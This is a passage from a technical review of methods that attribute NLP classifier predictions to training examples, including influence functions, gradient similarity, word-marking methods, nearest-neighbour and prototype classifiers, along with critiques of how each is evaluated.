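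A successful removal test is evidence that a group of training examples matters, because it measures the effect of retraining without them instead of estimating it. It does not show that any single example in the group matters. The test can miss important examples that have near duplicates in the training set, because the duplicates can make up for their absence. It also compares the model with a newly trained one, which may have learned to make the same prediction in a different way.

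Many training examples can support the same prediction, so similarity and influence can both do well on this test even though their rankings correlate only modestly. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared rankings of 500 training examples for 100 inputs, leaving out the Hessian made little difference. Influence ranked the examples much as the gradient dot product did, and relative influence ranked them much as gradient cosine did.

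The main advantage of similarity is speed. On a graphics card from 2015, scoring the training set for one sentiment input took about 5 minutes with influence over BERT's top five layers, less than 0.01 seconds with influence over the last layer, and less than 0.0001 seconds with similarity. At those rates, all 1,821 test sentences would take about six days with five-layer influence and less than 0.2 seconds with similarity.

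### Which scores find word overlap

Han and colleagues had argued that influence functions can reveal a model's reliance on word overlap in NLI. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pairs from HANS, a data set designed to expose that reliance. For each pair that BERT wrongly labelled as entailment, they measured the word overlap between premise and hypothesis in the highest-ranked training pairs.

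| Score | Overlap in the top pair | Overlap in the top 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cosine, representations from an off-the-shelf sentence model | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Cosine, the classifier's own representations | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Dot product, the classifier's own representations | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Influence | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Relative influence | 0.55 | 0.56 |
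| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Raw influence barely beat random selection, 0.43 to 0.40. This may be close to the 2020 result, even though it seems to contradict the 2020 claim. The curve that Han and colleagues fitted implies only about 3 extra percentage points of overlap at three standard deviations from the mean influence score, which matches the 3-point gap here. They probably overstated a small effect, partly because they had a striking set of examples for the manager and the secretary.

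Relative influence and gradient cosine did almost as well as cosine similarity, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe the result as an advantage for similarity over gradients. The scores that did poorly, including the plain dot product of representations, all let long vectors dominate. Gradient cosine and cosine similarity nearly tied because they are almost the same calculation in this experiment, which used two labels and only the gradient of the last layer. Under those conditions, Hanawa and colleagues' formula reduces gradient cosine to the cosine between representations with a sign set by the labels, apart from a small correction if the layer has a bias term.

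The off-the-shelf sentence model did no better than chance, so the result depends on using the classifier's own representations. These evidently group pairs by word overlap, which is useful for a developer to know. But every HANS pair has complete overlap, so its neighbours will tend to have high overlap too, whichever training pairs the model learned the pattern from. The test shows that a score can help someone notice an artifact, but not whether the retrieved pairs caused it.

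### Randomised models and matching labels

Hanawa and colleagues proposed tests that don't require retraining the model on reduced data. They ran these tests on two image, two text and two tabular data sets. The text data sets were TREC, which contains questions of six types, and AG News, which contains news articles on four topics.

The randomisation test, adapted from work on saliency maps, checks faithfulness. It ranks the training examples for the same input twice, once using the trained model and once using an untrained one with random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the score does not depend on what the model learned. Any comparison of raw inputs fails, with a correlation of exactly 1. Comparisons of representations can also fail, as cosine similarity over all the hidden layers did for a small image network on handwritten digits. The correlation between its trained and untrained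 versions was 0.78, probably because even random layers keep similar images close together. The gradient-based scores all passed, as did cosine and Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer.

This test is easy to pass, so failing it is strong evidence against a score, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour. For example, gradient cosine for a linear classifier with two labels depends on the weights only through the predicted label. If the random model predicts the same label as the trained one, the two rankings are identical; otherwise they are exactly reversed. Over many inputs, the correlations of +1 and −1 would average out to about zero, and the score would pass even though it uses almost no information from the model.

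The other two tests address plausibility. The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked example has the label the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two new ones and trained the model on those. Sports and business articles might both become class A. The top-ranked example for a sports article should then be another sports article, although the model never saw the sports label.

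| Score | Identical class, TREC | Identical class, AG News | Identical subclass, average over all data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Influence | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The TREC and AG News columns are for recurrent networks. On AG News, influence did no better than picking an article at random, which would give the right topic one time in four. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, the only score that did well on all three tests.

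Their recommendation is sensible for choosing examples that users will accept. But the class test favours gradient cosine by design, because the error factor in gradient cosine's formula is never negative when the labels match and can be negative when they differ. Neither plausibility test measures influence. An article with a different label can strongly affect a prediction by helping the model learn the boundary between two topics, yet it would count as a failure here. Influence's low scores are therefore a reason to filter its top examples before showing them to users, but they are weak evidence about whether those examples affected the model.

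### Comparing influence estimates with retraining

Influence is supposed to estimate the effect of removing a training example and retraining, so retraining is the obvious way to check it. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for networks of increasing size in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

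Their smallest network classified 150 iris flowers from four measurements, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with about 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Even for the small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlation did not fall uniformly with network size, as two fairly deep networks reached 0.63 and 0.59 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

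On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The retraining may be as much to blame for this result as the influence estimates. When they trained the same model a little longer without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Changes of that size would hide the effect of removing a single image. Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups of examples instead.

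Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) developed this objection further in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times per setting and found no statistically significant effect of the network's depth or width. With a larger network, the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the model had left the low point of the loss that the influence formula describes. They concluded that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. But they also found that the correlation fell sharply on larger image networks. Whatever the cause, a user of a large network can't assume that an influence score predicts what would happen without that example.

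These experiments used images and flower measurements, so they are only indirect evidence about text classifiers. But BERT is much larger than any network in which the estimates did well.

Bae and colleagues define the quantity that influence functions estimate more closely than the effect of retraining. It is called the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the model's current parameters. The function gives the parameters θ that minimise

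(1/*n*) Σᵢ *D*ᵢ(θ, θˢ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖² + ε*L*(*z*, θ)

*D*ᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on training example *i* has moved from its current output. With cross-entropy loss, it compares the new probabilities with the current ones without using the example's label. The second term penalises movement away from the current parameters. The last term changes the weight of example *z*, and setting ε to −1/*n* corresponds to removing that example.

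When ε is zero, the current parameters minimise this expression, even if training stopped early or the ordinary loss has many low points. This avoids the two assumptions that BERT violates. The usual practical formula adds damping and replaces the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that this formula gives the exact influence for the new objective. The result is still a linear estimate of the effect of removing a whole example, but the quantity it estimates is well defined.

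The three-word classifier's weights of −1, +2 and −2 did not come from training on texts A to D, so retraining without B would produce quite different weights, from which nothing could be learned about the present ones. Bae and colleagues' quantity instead describes how the present weights would shift if the loss on B counted for less and the model otherwise kept its predictions as they are.

This makes influence scores better evidence about the model a user has, but it weakens the usual interpretation of them. A high score means that making the current model fit the example less well would affect this prediction, not that the model would have predicted something else if it had never seen the example.

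### AIDE and one-sided explanations

Nematov and colleagues argue that outliers crowd out relevant cases in lists of influential examples, and that these lists usually include only examples that support the prediction. For a message that a classifier correctly flagged as spam, the four most influential training texts were near copies of one another, all labelled spam. A user could learn that similar messages were spam, but not what separates spam from ordinary messages.

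Their method, AIDE, sorts training examples into four groups by the sign of their influence and by their label:

| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support | Support by contrast |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

It shows the two supporting groups when the prediction is correct, "support" and "oppose" when the case is ambiguous, and all four groups when the prediction is wrong. Within each group, it first keeps only examples with unusually large influence. It then picks a small set that maximises a weighted sum of influence, similarity to the input, and diversity (how much the chosen examples differ from one another). Nematov and colleagues weighted influence at 0.2 and similarity at 0.8. An outlier can therefore still appear if it resembles the input, whereas relative influence downweights outliers everywhere.

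In one ambiguous case, the classifier correctly labelled as spam a joke about a future full of tattooed old ladies. AIDE's supporting examples were other witty observations about life, also labelled spam, and its opposing examples were ordinary personal messages. A reader can infer from these examples that whoever labelled the data treated aphorisms as spam, which neither the message nor highlights over its words would reveal.

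Nematov and colleagues also asked 33 volunteers what they thought of AIDE's explanations, and all of them said the contrast between groups helped. The study did not compare AIDE with another method or test whether people understood the model better.

For a more objective test, they planted labelling rules in a set of text messages and checked whether the explanations recovered them. One rule was that French messages were spam. They added 110 French messages, labelled 88 of them "spam", and let the other 22 break the rule. Under a second rule, short messages with a question mark were spam, and under a third, messages with four consecutive digits were ordinary. In each cell below, the first number is the share of supporting examples that followed the rule, and the second is the share of opposing examples that broke it.

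| Method | French | Short question | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Influence | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Relative influence | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.15 |
| TracIn | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.31 |

Relative influence did well on Hanawa and colleagues' tests but does badly here, which Nematov and colleagues attribute to how it treats high-loss examples. Messages that break a rule have a high loss because they break it, so a score that ranks them lower hides the examples the user needs to see. Badly fitted examples can be a nuisance or the most informative part of an explanation, depending on what the user wants to find out.

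Planting a rule has an advantage over the other tests, because the researchers know why the model makes its predictions and can check that it learned the rule. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) use the same idea for images in *DualView*. They add an artificial mark to some training images of one class, find marked test images that the model wrongly assigns to that class, and check whether the top-ranked training image has the mark.

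But in both tests, the input contains the planted feature too. A search for messages similar to a French one will return French messages, and sorting them by label would separate those that follow the rule from those that break it, without influence scores. Nematov and colleagues did not include this search as a baseline. AIDE's selection gives similarity four times the weight of influence, so similarity may account for much of AIDE's lead over influence alone.

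## Explanations that mark words inside training examples, 2021 to 2025

When a method retrieves whole training texts, the user has to work out how each one relates to the prediction. This is much harder for a film review of several hundred words than for a short phrase like "not dull". Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* that people may be unable to take in a long training text as an explanation, and that the model's decision may depend on only one part of it. Several groups have tried to mark that part by applying feature attribution to the training text's score, rather than to the prediction as earlier methods did.

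### Dividing a training text's score among its words

For the three-word classifier, the gradient dot product is the product of the two prediction errors and a sum over shared words, so each shared word contributes its own part of the score. With the prediction errors held fixed, B's score of 0.256 comes entirely from "not", because "dull" does not occur in the input "not good". C's score of 0.145 comes equally from "not" and "good".

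Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, make the same split in neural networks. They compute gradients only for the embedding layer, where every word has its own parameters. If **g**₀(*w*) and **g**(*w*) are the gradients for word *w* from the input and the training text, the score is

Σ **g**₀(*w*) · **g**(*w*), summed over the words that occur in both texts

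and each term is one word's share.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, proposed a more general method, which they call training-feature attribution. It takes any score *I* for a training example *z* and asks how the score would respond to a small change in one of the example's words:

score of training word *t* = ∂*I*(*z*_test, *z*)/∂**e**ₜ

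Here **e**ₜ is the word's embedding, and averaging the components of the result gives one number per word. Koh and Liang derived a similar gradient in 2017 but used it to find small changes to training images that would make a model fail.

Zhang and colleagues mask a stretch of the training text, called a span, and subtract the gradient of the masked text. Without the Hessian, their score is

score of span = **g**₀ · (**g** − **g**_masked)

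These three calculations give different answers for texts B and C:

| Training text | Word | Errors held fixed | Gradient of the score | Deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: not dull | not | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.256 |
| B: not dull | dull | 0 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| C: not good | not | 0.072 | 0.178 | 0.113 |
| C: not good | good | 0.072 | −0.139 | −0.052 |

"Good" has two opposite effects on C's score. It raises the score because C shares the word with the input, but it also lowers the score by helping the model fit C's wrong label. Without it, the text would be "not" with the label "positive", the model's error would rise from 0.269 to 0.731, and the score would rise to 0.197. A calculation that holds the errors fixed counts only the first effect. A user who sees "good" highlighted in C therefore needs to know which calculation produced the colour, as with highlights on the input.

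In a neural network, a word's gradient also depends on the text around it. Yeh and colleagues showed this with NLI pairs that contain "not". For two pairs with the same label and the hypotheses "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", the product of the gradients for "not" was 0.34. It was −0.05 when the second pair used "not" only in the phrase "not only". The same training text can also matter to different inputs through different words. One training comment labelled non-toxic contained "too lazy" and "end it". For a toxic comment that called someone lazy, "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of the training comment's total score of −9.2. For another that urged the reader to end their life, "end" accounted for −3.12 of −3.45.

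They also tested whether the training texts with the highest total scores affected the model's output. For 40 comments, they deleted between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training comments and retrained ten times at each size. Deleting the comments their method ranked highest lowered the model's output for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for a last-layer version of TracIn. A simple baseline that multiplied word overlap by the two errors lowered it by 0.067, so shared words explain much of the gain on this task. On NLI the baseline had almost no effect, while their method, restricted to the ten words with the largest gradients in each text, lowered the output by 0.198. This is better evidence about small groups of examples than most removal tests provide, but it doesn't test whether the method divides the scores correctly among words.

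### Marked spans in restaurant reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on classifying sentiment toward a named aspect of a restaurant or place. A review may praise the service but criticize the food, so its label depends on the aspect, and only part of the text is relevant. To find that part, they asked a reading comprehension model questions such as "How is the service?" They explained 200 predictions on each of two data sets, using classifiers that were 88.3% and 97.6% accurate.

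To evaluate the results, they proposed a measure called semantic agreement. It represents a span by the difference between the model's representation of the full text and its representation of the text with the span masked. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the input's span and the spans in the top *K* training texts. These are the results for the restaurant reviews, with *K* = 10 and all figures in percent:

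| Score | Spans masked | Semantic agreement | Same label as the input | Accuracy lost, top 20% removed | Accuracy lost, top 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | None | 14.2 | 21.6 | 9.8 | 28.6 |
| Influence | Training text | 17.2 | 25.7 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Influence | Both texts | 21.7 | 65.4 | 3.6 | 18.1 |
| Gradient products | None | 15.9 | 38.2 | 9.8 | 22.3 |
| Gradient products | Training text | 22.7 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
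| Gradient products | Both texts | 23.9 | 78.0 | 16.1 | 18.1 |

(The gradient products come from three slightly altered copies of the final model, which avoids the Hessian and the older checkpoints that TracIn uses.)

Masking spans in both texts did best on the first two measures on both data sets. For a review that praised the food but complained about slow service, this method returned a review that found the food mediocre and the service "pretty good". Plain influence returned one about the atmosphere and the wine list. Masking only the training text did much worse on labels. A possible reason, based on the small classifier, is that deleting a word that helps the model fit a text, like "good" in C, can raise the text's score.

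Plain influence did better than the span methods in the retraining test. Removing the half of the training data that it ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing the half chosen by any span method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retraining is too random to be a reliable measure. They may be right, but the measure they prefer compares full texts with masked ones, as their method does, so it is likely to favour their method whether or not the spans influenced the model. They also claim that semantic agreement matches human judgment better than older measures do, but their main results include no human ratings.

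### Exposing known and unknown artifacts

Pezeshkpour and colleagues had the more practical goal of helping developers find artifacts. One known artifact is the numerical rating, such as "8/10", that some film reviews contain. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Replacing each rating with its opposite changed 34% of the predictions, so the model was using the ratings.

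They then checked how often each method put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words. To combine the words from many training texts, they took the top word from each text in the most and least influential 10% and counted which words came up most often. Alternatively, they fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential by their words. For word overlap in NLI, they used pairs from HANS and checked whether the top word in a retrieved training pair appeared in both sentences of that pair.

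| Method | Ratings found (%) | Overlapping word marked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Input words, gradients | 64.0 | |
| Input words, integrated gradients | 78.0 | |
| Relative influence, all words equal | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Relative influence and gradients | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence and integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| Similarity and gradients | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similarity and integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
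| Similarity and logistic regression | 99.0 | |

The best combinations found ratings more often than highlights on the input did. Two combinations did worse than integrated gradients alone, and one of them, relative influence with logistic regression, found ratings in only 48% of cases.

On HANS, marking words added only about six to eight points to relative influence. The similarity variants did far better, but without a figure for similarity alone, it is impossible to tell how much of that came from the marks and how much from the retrieved pairs. The similarity variants also mark the words that make a training text resemble the input in the model's representation, which may not be the words the model learned from.

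Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unreported artifacts. In a classifier of abusive tweets, they found none by reading whole influential tweets. Highlighting words in the input and marking words inside training tweets both picked out "you" and "@", and marking training tweets also picked out "!" and "white". Masking "white" changed the label of 33.3% of the tweets that contained it and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. Whole examples were more useful in a set of yes/no questions. The most influential examples for questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" often had that form too. When they changed such questions to "Is X different from Y?", every answer should have flipped, but only 23% did.

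### A test with nine developers

They also ran a user test with nine graduate students who had worked with similar models. They planted artifacts in the training reviews. In one version, they added one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", to every positive review that had a suitable place for it. The other versions used first names and pronouns. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task, could try new inputs on the model, and had to name the artifact.

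| Explanation | Artifacts identified (%) | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted input words | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with marked words | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw unmarked reviews gave up early. This supports the complaint about long training texts and counts against the idea that people find it natural to reason from examples. The gap between the lower two rows is much less certain, since it is based on nine students who each used each method once. Every planted artifact was also a single word, which suits any method that marks words. A pattern such as word overlap between two sentences would be a harder test.

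### A cause that is missing from the input

Pezeshkpour and colleagues argue that training-feature attribution, unlike highlights on the input, can reveal a pattern that the input does not contain. Their tests with ratings, overlap and planted words did not examine this, because the inputs contained the pattern. Bacha and George tested it with photographs, putting a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep but not of cows. The model learned to recognise sheep by the square, and then often mistook sheep without one for cows. A standard saliency map of such a mistake highlighted the sheep. When Bacha and George instead took the gradient of the gradient cosine with respect to the pixels of the most influential training image, the map highlighted the red square.

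The same could happen with text. For example, a classifier that learned to recognise positive reviews by their ratings might misjudge a positive review because it has no rating, rather than because of any word in it.

Bacha and George also checked whether the marked pixels affect learning. They took images held out of training, kept only a share of the pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the model for one step on each altered image. With the top 20% of pixels kept, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078, while with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. The difference was statistically reliable when up to 60% of the pixels were kept. However, one step of extra training is a small change and does not show what the model originally learned from those pixels. A comparable test on text would still be useful, since the text studies mostly measure whether the marks look right.

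Marking both items also shows which part of the training example corresponds to which part of the input. Yolcu and colleagues divided each training image's score among the components of the two representations and traced the shares back to pixels in both images. For a slanted 9 that a network classified as a 3, the maps matched strokes of the 9 with horizontal strokes in training images of 3s. Zhang and colleagues had already scored pairs of spans in text, although Yolcu and colleagues believed that their own method was the first to mark both sides. Such marks spare readers some of the mapping that Gick and Holyoak's subjects found hard.

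### One framework for words, examples and neurons

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers have developed nearly the same methods several times under different names. In their framework, an attribution method is a function that assigns scores for a given output. It can score the features of the input, the training examples, or the model's components, such as single neurons or layers. The correspondence between the first two is close:

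| Technique | For input words | For training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Word removal | Retraining without the example |
| Take a gradient | Gradient times input | Gradient dot product |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn |
| Fit a linear model to many removals | LIME | Datamodels |

(Datamodels, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, come from training a model on many random subsets of the data and predicting its output from which examples each subset contained.)

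The framework is useful for transferring ideas between the two fields, and it explains why redundant words cause problems in word attribution much as duplicate examples do in training-example attribution. The questions still differ when the technique is shared, because removing a word means running the same model on a different text, whereas removing a training example produces a different model. Zhang, Han and colleagues describe the types of attribution as complementary, but leave open when they support or contradict one another.

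The three-word classifier shows how word scores and training-example scores fit together. Its word scores are its weights. A training step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the weight of "not" from −1 to −0.905, which would raise the score of "not good" from 1 to 1.095. Because the word scores describe the weights that the model applies to this input, and B's score describes how training on B changes one of those weights, neither can refute the other.

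A prediction depends on the input directly and on the training data through the model's parameters, so highlighted words and influential examples each show part of what it depends on. The only conflict between showing one and showing the other is that the user's time is limited, and the student test suggests that reading an example without marks can be a poor use of that time. Examples that are only similar to the input are less clearly part of the explanation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that shows scores for the words of a prompt beside training documents, under the name "influence tracing". The tool finds those documents by a nearest-neighbour search, so they resemble the prompt but may not have shaped the answer.

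## Classifiers that predict from training examples, 2017 to 2024

A developer can build a classifier that labels each input by a majority vote of the nearest training examples. The examples shown to explain a prediction are then the ones that decided it, rather than ones that merely resemble the input, and anyone can check their effect by counting the votes.

For instance, a developer could discard the three-word classifier's weights and give "not good" the majority label of its three nearest neighbours by word counts. These are C ("not good"), A ("good") and B ("not dull"), all labelled positive, so the prediction is still "positive". C, which was a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the original classifier, is a faithful part of the explanation here because its label is one of the three counted. Correcting that label would leave a 2–1 majority for "positive". If only the nearest neighbour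 counted, the same correction would change the prediction to "negative".

Word counts measure similarity crudely, so researchers have mostly kept a trained neural network's representations and replaced only the last step, which turns a representation into a label.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They mainly wanted to detect inputs on which a network's prediction deserves no trust, since networks often give high probabilities to wrong labels. Their method leaves training unchanged. It stores every layer's output for every training image and then handles a new image as follows:

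1. At each layer, it finds the 75 training images whose representations are closest to the new one.
2. For each possible label *j*, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not *j*. This count is the nonconformity of *j*.
3. It compares the count with those of several hundred held-out images, each scored for its true label. The share of held-out images with a count at least as high is *p*ⱼ.
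4. It predicts the label with the highest *p*ⱼ. That value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest value is its confidence.

Suppose a network has four layers and therefore 300 votes, 290 for "7" and 10 for "1". The nonconformity of "7" is 10, the number of votes for other labels, and the nonconformity of "1" is 290. If 600 of 750 held-out images score 10 or more, the credibility of "7" is 0.80. If only 15 score 290 or more, *p* for "1" is 0.02 and the confidence is 0.98.

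The vote was about as accurate as the network's output layer, with 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. On distorted images and images of classes missing from the training data, the vote's average credibility was below 10%, while the networks' own probabilities were between 20% and 50%.

### Neighbours in text classification

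Zhiguo Wang and colleagues had already combined neural text classifiers with nearest neighbours in 2017. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the layer-by-layer vote to six text tasks, including sentiment and NLI. Replacing the output layer with the vote never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. As they describe the algorithm, the vote counts the labels that the model predicted for the neighbouring training texts, whereas Papernot and McDaniel count the labels in the training data. Counting predicted labels would hide a labelling error whenever the model classifies the mislabelled text correctly, because that text would count towards its correct label.

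Wallace and colleagues used the neighbours' vote to score words, removing each word and measuring how far the share of neighbours with the predicted label fell. On film review sentences averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for ordinary word removal and 5.32 for gradients. It also handled some words better in context. They rewrote 66 positive sentences to include phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 with gradients, 1.68 with ordinary word removal and 7.9 with the vote. However, the vote had more trouble than ordinary word removal with redundant words, and in some reviews it gave no word a significant score.

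Although Papernot and McDaniel had found the neighbours useful for images, Wallace and colleagues found no neighbouring training texts that people could interpret as explanations for sentiment or NLI. A single prediction could also depend on as many as 375 votes, from 75 neighbours at each of up to five layers.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, had more success with examples. They used only the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, and gave closer neighbours more weight. With *dᵢ* as the squared distance to neighbour *i*, its weight is

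*wᵢ* = e^(−*dᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(−*dⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbours and *T* controls how quickly weight falls with distance. If *T* is 1, neighbours at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Their classifier used this vote only when the network's highest probability was below a threshold. On ANLI, a set of NLI pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, the vote raised accuracy from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT and from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa. On HANS, BERT did better on pairs without entailment, but its overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so it must have lost about as much on the entailed pairs. The neighbours decide the label only when the probability is below the threshold, which limits what they can explain. For other predictions, they are similar examples found after the network has chosen the label.

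Rajani and colleagues nevertheless describe the neighbours as the training examples "responsible for" a prediction. To support this, they trained BERT on 1,666 NLI pairs, removed the 10% that the search retrieved most often, and retrained. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random pairs. This shows that frequently retrieved pairs matter to the model's overall accuracy, but not that a particular input's neighbours caused its prediction, because they never removed one input's neighbours to see whether its prediction changed.

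The neighbours were useful for finding problems in the data. BERT wrongly predicted contradiction for a pair about a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air. Its nearest neighbours were other pairs that mentioned colours, all labelled contradiction, and LIME's word scores confirmed that the model relied on the colour words. Rajani and colleagues also deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training pairs, then flagged the nearest neighbour of an input whenever its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the mislabelled pairs. Finding as many by checking pairs in order of training loss would have required going through about 65% of the data.

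### Prototype networks

A classifier doesn't need to search the whole training set for neighbours if a few learned prototypes can represent it. Oscar Li and colleagues introduced prototype-based neural networks for images in 2018, and *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) adapted them to text. The ProtoTEx classifier labels sentences from news articles as propaganda or not.

A prototype in this network is a vector of the same kind as a text's representation. The network measures the squared distance from the input's representation **x** to each of 20 prototypes **p**ⱼ, and a linear layer turns the 20 distances into scores for the two labels. Training minimises

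*L* = *L*_ce + λ₁*L*_p1 + λ₂*L*_p2

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. *L*_p1 is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training example, and minimizing it keeps every prototype close to some real text. *L*_p2 is the average squared distance from each training example to its nearest prototype, and minimizing it ensures that every text has a prototype near it.

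Ordinary sentences are hard to represent with prototypes because they share only the absence of propaganda. Das and colleagues gave them a single prototype and alternated between training it and training the other 19. They also rescaled the distances for each input to keep the prototypes from bunching together. Rescaling increased the number of different sentences among the five training sentences nearest to each prototype from 17 to 88, out of a possible 100.

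| Classifier | Macro-F1 on propaganda |
|---|---|
| BART-large, ordinary output layer | 0.75 |
| BERT-large, ordinary output layer | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours on BART-large | 0.67 |
| Prototypes without the special training for ordinary sentences | 0.62 |
| Prototypes without rescaled distances | 0.69 |
| Full prototype network | 0.75 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The full network matched BART, the language model that supplies its representations, so using prototypes did not appear to affect accuracy.

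Das and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design because the prototypes determine the label. This is true of the prototypes, but they are vectors, which people can't read, so users see the training sentence nearest to each of the top five instead. The network doesn't use those sentences when it predicts, so deleting one from storage would change the explanation but not the prediction. The display also leaves out the other 15 prototypes, which contribute to the score.

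### Wrapper boxes

Su and colleagues' wrapper boxes (2024) avoid training a special network. They fine-tune an ordinary language model on the task, discard its output layer, and average its last hidden representations over the words to get one vector per text. They then fit one of three simple classifiers to these vectors:

- Nearest neighbours: the five closest training texts vote, with equal weight.
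- A decision tree: a short series of yes/no tests on the vector's components leads to a group of training texts, called a leaf, and the majority label in the leaf becomes the prediction.
- Clusters: the method divides the training texts into as many groups as there are labels. The input gets the majority label of the group whose centre is closest.

They tested these on two tasks. ToxiGen contains statements about social groups that GPT-3 generated and people rated for toxicity. The 6,980 training statements include about three benign ones for every toxic one. E-SNLI has 549,361 training pairs for NLI. These are the results with DeBERTa-large, the most accurate of the three language models they fine-tuned:

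| Classifier | ToxiGen: accuracy (%) | ToxiGen: toxic statements found (%) | e-SNLI: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output layer | 82.8 | 73.9 | 91.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 68.3 | 91.0 |
| Decision tree | 82.6 | 62.1 | 91.9 |
| Clusters | 82.2 | 69.4 | 90.9 |

Accuracy barely changes, but all three simple classifiers miss more toxic statements than the original. The decision tree finds almost 12 percentage points fewer of them, which would matter to a moderator.

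Su and colleagues call performance "largely comparable" and report that 12% to 27% of the differences were statistically significant. They calculate these percentages from 48 comparisons per data set, but their tables contain only 36 (three language models, three simple classifiers and four measures). By their own *p*-values, 7 of 36 differences (19%) were significant on ToxiGen and 13 of 36 (36%) on e-SNLI. The simple classifier did better in three of the seven on ToxiGen and in none of the 13 on e-SNLI, though its largest loss of accuracy on e-SNLI was only 2.8 points. The lack of significance on ToxiGen is also weak evidence of equality, because with 940 test statements a difference in accuracy must be about 3.4 points to reach significance.

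The clusters are the most surprising success, since they reduce the whole training set to two or three centres. They probably work because fine-tuning had already mostly separated the vectors by label before the simple classifier received them. On ToxiGen, one cluster contained 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other contained 1,671 toxic statements and 129 benign ones.

Su and colleagues also report large gains over instruction-tuned language models such as Mistral 7B, whose accuracy on ToxiGen rose from 68.6% to about 79%. This comparison favours the wrapper boxes, because they learned from labelled examples and the language models had only a prompt. In this version, the raw representations sometimes gave poor results, so Su and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression and used its output scores as the features. With two labels, those scores are equivalent to a single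 number, so a text's "nearest neighbours" are the texts to which the regression gives almost the same score, and they may have nothing else in common with the input.

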